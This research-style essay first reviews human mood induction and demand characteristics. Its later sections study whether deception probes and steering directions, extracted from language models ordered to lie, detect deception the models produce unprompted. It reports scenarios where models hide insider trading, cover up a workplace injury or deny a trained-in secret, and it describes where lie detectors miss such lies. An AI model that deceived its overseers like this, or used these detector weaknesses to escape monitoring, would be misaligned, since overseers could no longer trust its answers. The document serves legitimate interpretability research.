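Lench, Flores and Bench (2011) looked for effects beyond self-report in a meta-analysis of 687 studies (49,473 adults) that induced happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety. They found that changes in reported experience, behaviour and physiology tended to occur together, but changes in thinking and judgement mostly did not follow the others. They concluded that each emotion organises a person's responses. If so, inductions produce something close to a state in the functional sense.

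Lindquist, Siegel and colleagues (2013), in *The Hundred-Year Emotion War*, replied that the data do not support separate emotions. Lench and colleagues had tested whether two emotions differed in any way, without predicting a direction for each measure. Even on that generous test, differences between negative emotions were clear only in self-report, where they ranged from 0.24 to 1.61. None of the differences in this table is statistically significant:

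| Emotions compared | Physiology | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Anger and anxiety | 0.06 (27 studies) | 0.20 (5 studies) |
| Anger and sadness | 0.19 (14 studies) | −0.18 (6 studies) |
| Anxiety and sadness | 0.11 (20 studies) | −0.12 (4 studies) |

We would expect this pattern if an induction made people feel generally bad and they chose a word for the feeling based on the experimenter's cues. Lindquist and colleagues prefer a related explanation that doesn't involve compliance, in which people construct an emotion by interpreting a general bodily feeling in context. Two people in the same bodily state can then really feel different emotions, one anger and the other anxiety.

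The table does not show that negative emotions have identical effects. Four to six studies are too few to rule out a moderate difference in behaviour. The physiological figures also combine measures such as heart rate and skin conductance, so opposite changes could cancel out.

The table compares emotions with each other and not with a neutral condition, so it does not show that inductions leave the body unchanged. In a meta-analysis of 202 studies of involuntary bodily responses, Siegel (2018) found average increases in 59.4% of the measures. The clearest differences in both physiology and behaviour are between pleasant and unpleasant emotions. There is therefore fair evidence that inductions change more than questionnaire answers, but the evidence is much stronger for a good or bad mood than for a particular emotion. The bodily evidence is also limited because acting out anger with enough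 energy could raise someone's heart rate too.

### Does a procedure raise only the intended emotion?

An induction is specific if it raises the target emotion and leaves others alone. This may never strictly happen, since Joseph and colleagues found that inducing positive emotions reduces negative ones and vice versa. The practical problem is that a procedure for one negative emotion often raises several, so an experiment on anger might be measuring the effects of sadness.

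Autobiographical recall can also induce emotions other than the intended one, as Mills and D'Mello (2014) showed in two experiments in *On the Validity of the Autobiographical Emotional Memory Task for Emotion Induction*. In the first, writing about an angry experience produced anger, but it also produced more disgust and sadness than writing about a frightening one. In the second, writing about a sad experience produced more sadness, disgust, fear and anger than writing about a happy one. Most of the recent studies they reviewed would have missed such effects because the researchers asked participants only about the intended emotion afterwards.

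An experiment with 53 first-year psychology students compared the specificity of film and recall. In the film condition, 29 students watched a 1-minute-47-second video of people mistreating cats and dogs, which ended with a man repeatedly kicking his dog. Nobody asked them to become angry. The other 24 spent ten minutes writing about something that had made them angry. Each student also did a calm version of the same task, either watching a documentary clip about dogs or writing about a serene memory. The table gives the average increases over the students' initial ratings on a seven-point scale.

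| | Cruelty video | Angry memory |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in anger | 3.36 | 1.41 |
| Increase in sadness | 2.45 | 0.37 |
| Difference | 0.91 | 1.04 |

The video was the stronger induction, but whether it was less specific depends on the measure. Sadness rose 73% as much as anger after the video and 26% as much after the memory. In absolute terms, anger rose about one point more than sadness in both groups. After either procedure, students rated themselves about as sad as they were angry. This was possible in the memory group, despite the small rise in sadness, because those students had started out sadder than they were angry.

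The memory group reported much less anger than the video group, although they were explicitly asked for anger and their task took more than five times as long. If students had only been reporting the requested emotion, the memory group should have reported at least as much. Compliance may still explain why their answers looked specific to anger, since students who have just been asked for anger know that the questions about sadness are irrelevant. The video group also had some warning, because the advertisement for the experiment mentioned distressing scenes of animal cruelty.

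In the recall group, students who were generally prone to anger reported larger increases in anger, but this trait had little to do with responses to the video. People prone to anger may have more vivid grievances to remember, or may be readier to call themselves angry. Either way, an experiment that uses recall to induce anger can end up partly comparing anger-prone people with calmer ones.

This experiment tested only one video on a small group of students, so it cannot establish that films in general are stronger. In Lench and colleagues' much larger collection, visual material had less effect on anger than recall did. The result for specificity also differed in an earlier comparison by Salas and colleagues (2012), where recalled stories raised unintended emotions more than film clips did but were also more intense overall. In both experiments, the more intense procedure raised unintended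 emotions more, so intensity may matter more than whether the material comes from a film or a memory.

### Evidence on recalled memories

Fernández-Pérez and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of autobiographical induction but could pool only nine, which included 797 people in total. Most of the pooled inductions used positive or neutral memories. After people recalled positive memories, their negative feelings fell by 0.92 standard deviations and their positive feelings rose by 0.70.

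These figures probably overstate the effect of a happy memory. In three of the eight positive inductions, researchers had first put people in a bad mood. Negative feelings then fell by 1.39, compared with 0.57 in the other five. But neutral memories also reduced negative feelings, by 0.39 when no bad mood had been induced first. For people in an ordinary mood, the happy content may therefore account for only about 0.18 of the 0.57 drop. This estimate is rough because it compares different studies and the "neutral" tasks varied a good deal.

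The evidence on negative memories is even more limited, with only three inductions. Negative feelings rose by 1.07 on average, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.99 to a rise of 3.14. Positive feelings fell more reliably, by 0.93. Individual experiments report clear effects on sadness and anger, so the procedure may well work, but this meta-analysis does not show how strongly.

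In one experiment in the review, Nourkova and Gofman (2022) asked people to describe events from their own past or to describe a past event on behalf of a favourite fictional character. Describing happy events raised positive feelings in both groups, and only slightly more when the memory was the person's own. Speaking for a character may therefore change the speaker's own mood. Alternatively, both groups may have reported feeling happier because they knew that a happy story is supposed to make people happy.

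The results for unhappy memories are harder to explain by compliance. Describing an unhappy event from their own lives reduced people's negative feelings. If they had simply reported the mood the task suggests, they would have reported more negative feelings. The result also shows that asking for an unhappy memory doesn't guarantee an unhappy subject.

### What film and recall control

A film shows everyone the same content, and the experimenter can avoid naming a mood. But its effects may come from the content rather than the mood. After the cruelty video, students might judge a stranger harshly because they were angry, or because they had just seen how cruel people can be. The calm documentary controlled for the presence of dogs, but not for cruelty. Several films with unrelated plots would help if they all produced the same mood.

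Recalled content varies from person to person. One student writes about an unfaithful partner and another about an unfair grade, so the details tend to average out over a group. Averaging over more people does not remove the request for anger, which they all received, or any theme that most angry memories share, such as being wronged.

Researchers can make the request less direct by asking for a type of event instead of an emotion. Fernández-Pérez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Seebauer and colleagues (2016) asked people for positive memories of either achievements or important relationships. Memories of achievements produced more pride, and memories of relationships produced more love. The method gives researchers some control over the emotion without naming it, though most people could guess that remembering a graduation should make them proud.

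There is little evidence that researchers lose much by choosing the content themselves, even though the personal material used in recall might be expected to be more moving. In a clinical sample, *Relative effectiveness of emotion induction procedures and the role of personal relevance* found no significant difference in negative feelings between standard and personally chosen films, pictures and music. Mageras and colleagues likewise found that matching a clip to what a person seeks in life (pleasure, meaning or absorption in an activity) did not make it more effective.

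Because film and recall have different weaknesses, a result that appears with both is more convincing than a stronger result with only one. Suppose people judge strangers more harshly after watching a video of cruelty with no other instruction, and also after writing about an angry memory. The video's plot cannot explain the effect of the writing, and an explicit request for anger cannot explain the effect of the video. Two separate artefacts could still produce the same behaviour, but that is less likely if subjects would not think to connect the behaviour with anger. The same reasoning applies to a language model that reads a story or is asked for an emotion.

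## What research on demand characteristics found

Subjects who read Velten statements, watch films or recall memories may work out what the researcher expects and then supply it. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, developed this suspicion into a theory and proposed ways to test it. More recent experiments measure the effect by telling people what the researcher expects. People usually change their behaviour only a little in response, but some of the likely reasons do not apply to language models.

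### The good subject

Orne describes asking acquaintances for a favour and, once they agreed, telling them to do five push-ups. They typically asked "Why?", while others who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment asked "Where?" in response to the same request.

His laboratory then looked for a task that people would refuse. Each subject received about 2,000 sheets of random digits and had to add every neighbouring pair, which meant 224 sums per sheet. The experimenter took away the subject's watch, promised to return eventually, and gave up after five and a half hours. In another version, subjects had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next. They still tended to continue for several hours, and afterwards explained the task as a test of endurance or something similar. The trials were informal, with three or four people per group, so they show how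 far some subjects will go but not how common this is.

Orne's explanation is that subjects share the researcher's hope that the study will contribute to science, and want their own part in it to be useful. Many ask at the end whether they ruined the experiment. A "good subject" therefore tries to work out the purpose of the study and behave in a way that supports its hypothesis. Subjects can infer the purpose from demand characteristics such as campus rumours, the advertisement, the laboratory and the procedure. For example, if researchers give the same test before and after a treatment, almost anyone can guess that they expect the score to change.

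Orne thought that subjects play the role largely without being conscious of it. He also suspected that cues influence subjects most when they convey the experiment's purpose without making it obvious. Subjects who realise exactly what the researcher wants may try so hard to be honest that they respond in the opposite way, so an open request is not necessarily the strongest form of demand.

### Asking people what they would have done

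Asking subjects afterwards whether they guessed the hypothesis can miss those who did. Subjects may not admit it because doing so could spoil the data, and researchers have little reason to press them because they don't want to lose that data. Corneille and Lush (2023), in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, cite a study in which researchers stated the hypothesis at the start, yet no participant later admitted to knowing it. Questioning can also lead subjects to claim knowledge they didn't have. In 1969, Page used a 17-item questionnaire to argue that people acquire conditioned attitudes only if they know what the experimenter wants. Staats replied that the questionnaire itself pressured people to say they had worked out the experiment's purpose.

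Even an honest answer is hard to interpret, because subjects may have inferred the hypothesis from their own behaviour. Orne's pre-inquiry control avoids this problem. The researcher takes new people from the same population, shows them the materials and explains what subjects have to do, but does not let them do it. These people then say what they think the study is meant to show, and they can also fill in the tests as if they had gone through the procedure.

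If people who are only asked to predict the results give the same answers as real subjects, demand becomes a plausible explanation but not a proven one, because people can also predict genuine effects. Anyone could correctly predict that hitting your thumb with a hammer hurts. Likewise, people's ability to predict that a death scene makes viewers sad is weak evidence that viewers only pretend to be sad.

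A more direct test keeps the treatment the same and changes only the cues. Orne did this for sensory deprivation, in which people spend hours with very little to see or hear. He suspected that some of its reported effects came from the alarming preparations. His subjects sat for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group signed release forms and had a red panic button. A control group of ten had no button and was told it was a control group. Of 14 measures, 13 differed between the groups in the direction predicted from sensory deprivation, six of them significantly at the 10% level. We would expect one or two significant differences by chance. The cues alone can therefore produce some of the effects, although real deprivation may add others.

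### Telling people to fake hypnosis

The simulator control removes the treatment but is meant to keep the cues. In Orne's hypnosis studies, one experimenter told people who could not enter hypnosis to fake it for a second experimenter. The second experimenter saw them and highly trained hypnotic subjects in random order, without knowing who was faking, and so was more likely to treat everyone the same way. Simulators could deceive even well-trained hypnotists.

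Suppose that hypnotised subjects hold out an arm for a time $R$, which is the sum of an effect of hypnosis, $h$, and an effect of trying to meet expectations, $d$. Simulators have only the cues to go on, and hold out their arms for a time $F$. If both groups last six minutes, then

$$h + d = F = 6$$

The hypnotised subjects may only have been meeting expectations ($h = 0$, $d = 6$). It is equally possible that hypnosis produced the entire effect ($h = 6$, $d = 0$) and the simulators guessed correctly what it would look like. As with Velten's acting groups, a match shows only that faking could explain the behaviour. Orne says explicitly that simulators indicate how much demand could account for if the real subjects took full advantage of the cues, which they may not have done.

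A difference between the groups is more informative. If hypnotised subjects behave in a way that simulators do not, the cues, at least as simulators used them, are not enough to produce that behaviour. The usual reasoning, given on the website Hypnosis and Suggestion (2014), is that people who are hard to hypnotise will try to please the experimenter as much as anyone else, so demand cannot explain the difference.

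This reasoning holds only if the two groups are otherwise alike, and they are not entirely alike. The simulators cannot be hypnotised, and like Velten's actors, they may overact. If they hold out their arms for nine minutes and the hypnotised subjects for six, the extra three minutes could just come from trying harder.

### Adding demand on purpose

Simulators give an idea of what demand could do at most. To find out what it does in ordinary experiments, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, deliberately pushed people in both directions. They begin with a model in which a person chooses an action $a$, such as an amount of money to give away, to maximise

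$$U(a) = v(a) + a\,\varphi\,E[h]$$

Here $v(a)$ is what the person gets from the action itself, and $\varphi$ is how much they want to please the researcher. The value of $h$ is +1 if the researcher wants a high action and −1 if the researcher wants a low one, and $E[h]$ is the person's best guess of $h$. Demand has no effect if people have no idea which the researcher wants ($E[h] = 0$) or do not care ($\varphi = 0$).

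The researchers can now tell some people that they want a high action and others that they want a low one. If the average actions are $a^+$ and $a^-$, the action that people would take without any demand, $a$, should lie between them:

$$a^- \le a \le a^+$$

For this to hold, people must generally move towards the stated wish, not away from it, and the added message must be stronger than any cues already in the experiment.

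The same method gives limits for the difference between two conditions, which is what most experiments measure. De Quidt and colleagues imagine a person who would naturally give $4 out of $10 in either of two versions of the Dictator Game. In version 0 the person infers that the researcher wants generosity and gives $5, while in version 1 they infer the opposite and give nothing. The experiment finds a difference of −$5, although the true difference is zero. Random assignment does not help, because the version itself supplies the cue. Now suppose that deliberate demand moves giving between $3 and $6 in version 0, and between $0 and $5 in version 1. The true difference must lie between the two extreme combinations:

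$$0 - 6 = -6 \quad\text{and}\quad 5 - 3 = +2$$

Since this range includes zero, the researcher could not conclude that the version matters.

The experiments had about 19,000 participants and covered 11 standard tasks, including games about trust, risk and lying. The gap in this table is the difference, in standard deviations, between people pushed towards a high action and people pushed towards a low one.

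| Message | Wording | Average gap | Range across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will..." | 0.13 | near 0 to 0.29 |
| Strong | "You will do us a favor if you..." | 0.6 | 0.23 to 1.06 |

Participants changed their behaviour little when they learned what the researcher expected, and over four times as much when asked for a favour. Even the request did not overturn the finding that people work harder when paid for performance. Few people did the opposite of what the researchers wanted. According to de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth's *Online Appendix*, 180 of 266 people in a Dictator Game complied with the request and 7 defied it. In a task about risk, 146 of 247 complied and 16 defied it.

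Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether knowing the hypothesis makes a treatment look more effective. They repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and randomly told some of them what the researchers expected. In one experiment, people chose between news items from different outlets, and some first read that researchers expected them to prefer outlets friendly to their own party. Across the experiments, telling people what the researchers expected did not reliably increase the treatment effects.

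People may not have wanted to help, or they may not have known how. To separate these explanations, Mummolo and Peterson offered some participants 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, the bonus increased the effect by 14 percentage points in one experiment and by 5 in another, though the second result was only borderline significant. These workers could evidently produce the expected result but did not do so without payment. In samples from a survey company, even the bonus had no detectable effect.

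Inattention is a likely reason the experiments found no demand effects. Without any information, 33% of participants picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven, and stating it outright raised that share by only 14 and 19 points in the first two experiments. A 2019 blog post, *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention*, discusses the objection that inattention was the only reason demand effects were absent. Mummolo and Peterson have some evidence against this, since people who had correctly guessed the hypothesis of one experiment did not show a significantly larger effect in the next. But their estimated effect was 6 points larger, with a standard error of 4, so a moderate demand effect among attentive people remains possible.

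*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, by Coles and co-authors, combined 252 effects from 52 studies in which researchers manipulated what participants were told about the hypothesis. On average, responses moved towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations, but results varied so much that the effect in a new study could plausibly fall between 0.89 standard deviations towards the hypothesis and 0.46 away from it. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the reported spread, about a quarter of them go against the hypothesis. Researchers therefore cannot assume from the small average that the effect is small in any particular experiment.

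Economists are more confident about their own experiments. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) applied strong demand in opposite directions to the two conditions, as a dishonest researcher might. In four classic comparisons and three groups of subjects, they found no case where this removed or reversed the original result. In their review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with these effects. Neither finding transfers easily to mood, because in most of these tasks people choose between actions that have consequences for them, whereas changing a mood rating has none.

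### Demand that changes experience

So far, demand has appeared as something that distorts the measurement of a real effect. Corneille and Lush argue that it can also cause a real effect. They divide a subject's response into three parts. The subject may have guessed the hypothesis correctly, guessed wrongly, or formed no idea of it. They may want to comply with it or resist it. And they may do so in one of three ways, which matter most for the dispute about moods:

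- *Faking*: the subject knowingly gives a false response, for example by reporting sadness they do not feel.
- *Imagining*: the subject deliberately brings about the experience, as a reader does when absorbed in a novel.
- *Phenomenological control*: the subject brings about the experience in line with what they expect, but without realising that they are doing so. It feels as if it simply happened.

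Of the ways subjects can respond to demand characteristics, only faking leaves their experience unchanged. The idea of phenomenological control comes from hypnosis, where some people respond to suggestion with a paralysed limb or a hallucination. Corneille and Lush point out that these responses do not require a hypnotic trance, and suggestibility scales that do not mention hypnosis give results comparable to those that do. An ordinary experiment could therefore have the same effect on people who respond strongly to suggestion.

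In one experiment, people tasted distilled water and had to say whether it contained salt. It never did, but many reported salt, and in later interviews about 30% of participants said they would testify to it at a murder trial. Those people were probably not lying, though their stated willingness to testify is also a self-report, and some may have been defending an earlier answer. In other experiments, people have reported psychedelic effects from a placebo.

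If Corneille and Lush are right, an effect can be both real and due to demand. Someone told to feel sad may become sad because of the request. The counter-demand version of the Velten procedure could not rule this out, and the simulator control has a similar limit. People asked to simulate sadness might imagine a loss so vividly that they become sad, and the "faking" group would then include people who were actually sad.

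An instruction to be cruel could therefore induce a cruel state, in the functional sense, in a language model, so showing that the instruction caused the behaviour does not rule out such a state.

### A language model as a subject

The usual recipe for a trait direction resembles a hypnosis experiment with only simulators, so it does not allow Orne's comparison.

Demand effects are probably larger in language models than in people. In de Quidt and colleagues' equation, people respond weakly if they have not noticed what the researcher wants or do not care. Many survey participants missed a hypothesis they had just read. A language model can draw on every word of its prompt through attention, and developers have trained it to follow instructions, so it is more like a Mechanical Turk worker who has read carefully and is being paid to comply. This argument is based on how models work, and we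 cannot estimate the size of the effect from the human experiments.

Models can also respond to cues that no one intended, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it recognised the blackmail scenario as a test. Orne discusses a comparable difficulty with human subjects, who complied with apparently dangerous requests because they correctly assumed that the researchers had taken precautions. Their compliance was weak evidence of what they would do in real danger. Similarly, a model's harmful choice in an obviously fictional company may not show what it would do in a real one.

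An account of demand in models does not need the wish to please that Orne's theory relies on. A prompt about cruelty may lead to cruel text because cruel text tends to follow such prompts in the training data. The quantity $\varphi$ then measures how strongly the model's output follows the cue, whatever the reason. De Quidt and colleagues' limits still hold under this reading, as long as the output moves in the direction of the request. This condition can fail for harmful traits. When gpt-oss-20b refused to produce examples of evil, the request moved its output away from the trait, as it would in a person who defies the researcher.

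Language models avoid some of the practical problems with human subjects. A researcher can give one copy of a model the real procedure and tell another copy to fake its effects, so the two groups do not differ in hypnotisability or any other trait of the subject. Asking one copy the pre-inquiry questions does not affect another copy used in the experiment, and resetting the model removes any memory of earlier conditions. However, running the same model many times still gives evidence about only that model.

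The pre-inquiry control may be harder to interpret. A model trained on the psychology literature can predict the effect of a sad story without being affected by the story, much as people can predict the pain of a hammer blow without being hit. Describing the story also puts some of the sad material into the model's context, so the question could alter the state it is meant to leave unchanged.

If a faking model and an induced one give identical answers, researchers can still compare their activations. These will almost inevitably differ, because the two copies have read different text, and a probe like Wang and colleagues' can pick up the wording of a request in the first layer. A behavioural difference between hypnotised people and simulators was informative because both groups faced nearly the same cues. A difference in activations between two prompts is informative only if it also predicts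 or changes something that the wording of the prompts cannot explain.

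## Does a direction from instructed deception find uninstructed deception?

A researcher can order a language model to deceive, or give it a reason to deceive and leave the choice to the model. A direction extracted from orders to deceive should fail in the second case if it represents the order itself, but should work about as well as it does on instructed deception if portrayal and state share a representation. In experiments so far, the results fall between these predictions, with instructed directions detecting some uninstructed deception and missing a good deal of it. A direction's ability to cause deception is also a poor guide to how well it detects deception.

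### Probes trained on orders to deceive

The best-known test is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, February 2025). *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes the probe's training data. Each example pairs a system prompt that asks for honesty or deception with a simple true statement, which the researchers insert as the model's answer. They cut the statement's last five words and train the probe on the last five tokens that remain. Because the statements are true, the examples contain no actual lies, and the two groups differ only in the instruction. On the compliance view, the probe should therefore learn little besides the instruction.

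The researchers then tested the probe in scenarios where the model had a motive to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes one in which the model acts as a trading bot and receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that the probe reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on held-out deception. A direction that represented only an instruction to deceive should have done much worse.

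The false alarms make this result less decisive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues meant to set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary chatbot answers would trigger it, and reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code calculated the threshold from individual tokens instead of whole answers. With the correction, the detection rate on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. (The AUROCs do not depend on a threshold, so this error does not affect them.)

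Telling deception apart from ordinary answers is also an easy test. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that their probe responds partly to whether a scenario relates to deception. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that deception probes often wrongly flag sarcasm, "wrong answers only" games and requests to recite or translate a deceptive line. Some of the probe's success on insider trading may therefore come from the subject matter.

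A control by Jayabahu shows that a probe's high accuracy on its own training pairs is weak evidence that it detects lying. The experiment uses a game in which a model is supposed to tell an ally a secret bit (0 or 1) and tell a rival the opposite. For the control, Jayabahu inserted answers that named no value, so none of them could be a lie. A probe still separated honest from deceptive instructions, with an AUROC of at least 0.989 on its training pairs and 0.66 to 0.95 on new episodes and wordings.

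When the model writes its own answers, the order and the lie can come apart. Suppose that it lies at rate $d_{\text{honest}}$ under the honest instruction and $d_{\text{deceptive}}$ under the deceptive one, with equally many trials of each. On questions from rivals, "told to lie" and "lied" then agree on a share of trials equal to

$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\right]$$

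A Gemma model always obeyed, so $\gamma$ was 1 and no trial could be used to distinguish the two labels. A Llama model lied on 11.8% of trials without the deceptive instruction and 68.8% with it, so $\gamma$ was 0.785 and about a fifth of the trials were informative. Jayabahu also tested whether, among trials with the deceptive instruction, a probe trained on the instructions scored obedient lies above disobedient truths. The AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080 on the only two held-out wordings with enough cases. These results are too inconsistent to establish what the probe tracks, and they give no evidence that it reliably tracks lying.

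### Two directions in the same model

In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) extracted directions from both instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every system prompt contained a scenario and a fact, and the user then asked about the fact. In the instructed set, the prompt also told the model to answer honestly, to deceive by fabrication (asserting something false) or to deceive by omission (leaving out relevant truths).

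The uninstructed prompts gave the model an incentive to deceive but didn't tell it to. In one scenario, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a guard failure has injured a worker, and reporting it would bring heavy fines. The user asks, "Did a guard failure cause an injury on the press?" Luikham labelled the instructed answers according to the instruction the model was given, and used another language model, GPT-4.1 Mini, to judge the uninstructed ones.

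The instructed and uninstructed directions had a cosine of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, measured over the answer tokens at layer 35. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.011, although directions for unrelated concepts often overlap more than that. The cosines suggest a shared component, but as in the toy example with a cosine of 0.5, that component could be evasive wording instead of a deceptive state.

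The probe results are more direct evidence of what transfers from instructed to uninstructed deception. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on deceptive and honest answers, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Training data | Test data | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed, answer tokens | Instructed, answer tokens | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Uninstructed, answer tokens | Instructed, answer tokens | 0.980 | 0.999 |
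| Uninstructed, answer tokens | Uninstructed, answer tokens | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed, last prompt token | Uninstructed, answer tokens | 0.893 | 0.918 |
| Uninstructed, last prompt token | Uninstructed, last prompt token | 0.530 | 0.604 |

A probe trained on uninstructed deception detects instructed deception almost perfectly, but a probe trained on instructed deception detects uninstructed deception less well. This is partly because uninstructed deception is harder to detect with any probe. When each probe is tested on the other kind of deception, the uninstructed probe reaches 98% of the accuracy of a probe trained on that kind, and the instructed probe reaches 96%.

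However, 0.893 is the instructed probe's best result among the token positions Luikham tried, and it depends heavily on the layer. In one run, the same probe was at chance at layers 20 and 25 and reached only 0.638 at layer 30, so someone who had only instructed examples would not know which layer to use. The uninstructed probe scored at least 0.82 on instructed deception at every layer tested.

The instructed probe failed at classifying uninstructed deception by type. It correctly identified 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions, but 99.5% of honest answers. The uninstructed probe correctly identified at least 92% of each class in the instructed set.

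Even so, the instructed probe's results count against the literal compliance view. The probe was trained on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything deceptive, yet it could tell deceptive answers from honest ones when the prompts contained no instruction to deceive.

### Steering and the last prompt token

Luikham also used the directions for steering, adding them at layers 19 to 32 while the model answered. A judge rated the deceptiveness of the answers from 0 to 100. These are the average ratings with directions from the last prompt token at a strength of +1:

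| Prompts | Type | No steering | Instructed direction | Uninstructed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to deceive | Fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| Incentive to deceive | Omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Order to be honest | Fabrication | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
| Order to be honest | Omission | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

Random directions had little effect. The instructed direction was stronger overall, especially for fabrication. The exception was omission when the model had only an incentive to deceive, where the uninstructed direction was better at both causing and suppressing it. At a strength of −1, omission was 14.0 with the uninstructed direction and 17.4 with the instructed one. This exception matters because omission was by far the more common form of uninstructed deception.

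Few uninstructed answers were fabrications before steering, so Luikham separately measured how many of these steering made honest. The instructed direction made 96.6% of them honest, and the uninstructed direction 86.2%. These percentages match 28 and 25 cases out of 29, a difference too small to show that either direction suppresses fabrication better. Random directions also made 35% of the fabrications honest, so many of the fabrications were easy to disrupt.

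The directions that steered best came from the last prompt token, where a probe trained and tested on uninstructed deception could barely detect it, scoring 0.530. The instructed and uninstructed directions at that token were nearly orthogonal, with cosines of 0.052 for fabrication and 0.008 for omission.

The weak signal is not surprising, because a model given only an incentive to deceive may not settle on deception until it has written part of its answer. The activations at the last prompt token depend only on the prompt, so any difference there reflects which scenarios tend to lead to deception. A model instructed to deceive can prepare its answer before it starts writing. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found that probes at the last prompt token could predict whether a model would answer "True" or "False", whichever instruction it had received.

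A difference too small to classify single prompts can still give a useful steering direction. If the scores follow bell curves, an AUROC of 0.604 means that the two groups' averages are only about 0.37 standard deviations apart, but averaging over many prompts can reveal the direction of that difference. Luikham then scales the direction to a fixed length before adding it, so the added vector is the same length whether the original difference was small or large.

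The fact that a direction can steer a model is not evidence that it represents the naturally occurring state. On the same incentive prompts, two directions that were almost at right angles at layer 35 both made omission more common. They cannot both be the single direction the model follows when it omits something without being told to, although both could contribute to that behaviour. The instructed direction may only push the model towards following an instruction to deceive.

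Other experiments have found the same gap between how well a direction detects and how well it steers. Jayabahu compared two directions for the secret bit at one layer of a model instructed to deceive rivals. On trials where the bit was 1, steering along the direction that decoded the bit better could move the share of truthful answers only between 0.365 and 0.524, while steering along the other moved it between 0.161 and 0.929.

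Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues studied invented facts in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026). From layer 5 onwards, a direction separated fake names from real ones perfectly, but steering with it made fabrication worse. The direction that made the model refuse to answer detected fake names only weakly. Rotating the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction raised refusals from 13% to 60% on a held-out test. A direction can thus detect a state well without controlling it, so a failure to steer does not prove that the direction misses the state.

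### Rival explanations of the asymmetry

Luikham suggests that noisier labels may have helped the uninstructed probe by making it rely less on features of one setting. A simpler explanation is that the uninstructed set contains no order to deceive, so a probe trained on it can't learn to detect one. The instructed probe can get a perfect score by combining signs of deception with signs of the order, but the signs of the order are missing when nobody gives one. This fits a moderate version of the compliance view, in which an instructed direction represents both the instruction and something common to all deception.

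Instructed deception may also produce a stronger signal. If its activations lie further from those of honest answers, a threshold set on instructed examples will be too high for examples with a weaker signal. This could explain why the instructed probe recognised nearly every honest answer but so few fabrications and omissions. It can't explain the whole gap, because AUROC does not depend on a threshold and was still lower for the instructed probe (0.918) than for the uninstructed one (0.981). A stronger signal might also give a cleaner steering direction, which is how Luikham explains the instructed direction's strength.

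The machine judge adds some uncertainty. It agreed with a human on whether an answer was deceptive in 85% of cases for fabrication and 82% for omission. It also made a systematic error, sometimes rating answers as omissions because they left out details the user did not need, so the uninstructed omission direction may partly represent brevity. Luikham also tested only one model, on scenarios that another language model wrote.

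Finally, the model deceived much less reliably when it had only an incentive. Jayabahu shows that such a difference in reliability can produce a misleading contrast. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe for the secret bit ranked the bits exactly backwards (an AUROC of 0.000) when training had rewarded the model for deceiving rivals. It ranked them almost perfectly when a prompt told the model to deceive rivals, but the instructed model lied to them only 73.5% of the time. In other model families, where the trained and instructed models both deceived every rival and told every ally the truth, the AUROC was 0.000 for both.

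### Other kinds of lies

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, found a much larger gap than Luikham did. Most of their deceptive answers came from prompts with an added instruction to deceive, but some came from prompts without one. Their detector scored the deceptive answer above the truthful answer to the same scenario 90% to 100% of the time for instructed deception, but only 53% to 72% of the time for uninstructed deception. At its normal threshold, it flagged 9% of the uninstructed lies told by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 2% of those told by a 70-billion-parameter one.

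They caution that the missed lies were subtle. In one, a logistics AI used nearly the same words as the truthful answer to disclose that explosives had passed through its checks. Luikham kept only answers in which the judge found one clearly dominant type of deception, which may explain why the instructed probe did better there.

In 2025, Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues published Liars' Bench, a collection of prompted and trained lies. Probes of the Goldowsky-Dill type performed near chance in many of its settings. Cooney and colleagues tested whether the lack of an instruction to lie explained the poor performance. They fine-tuned Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female, which the models used when translating into French but denied when asked. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these trained lies.

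But that probe also scored about 0.5 when a prompt instructed an ordinary Qwen model to keep the same secret, so it failed on this kind of lie with or without an instruction. A second probe, which reads the model's reply to "did you lie?", scored 0.85 on the prompted secret but a median of only 0.65 on the fine-tuned models. The drop in its score is more plausibly due to how the model came to lie.

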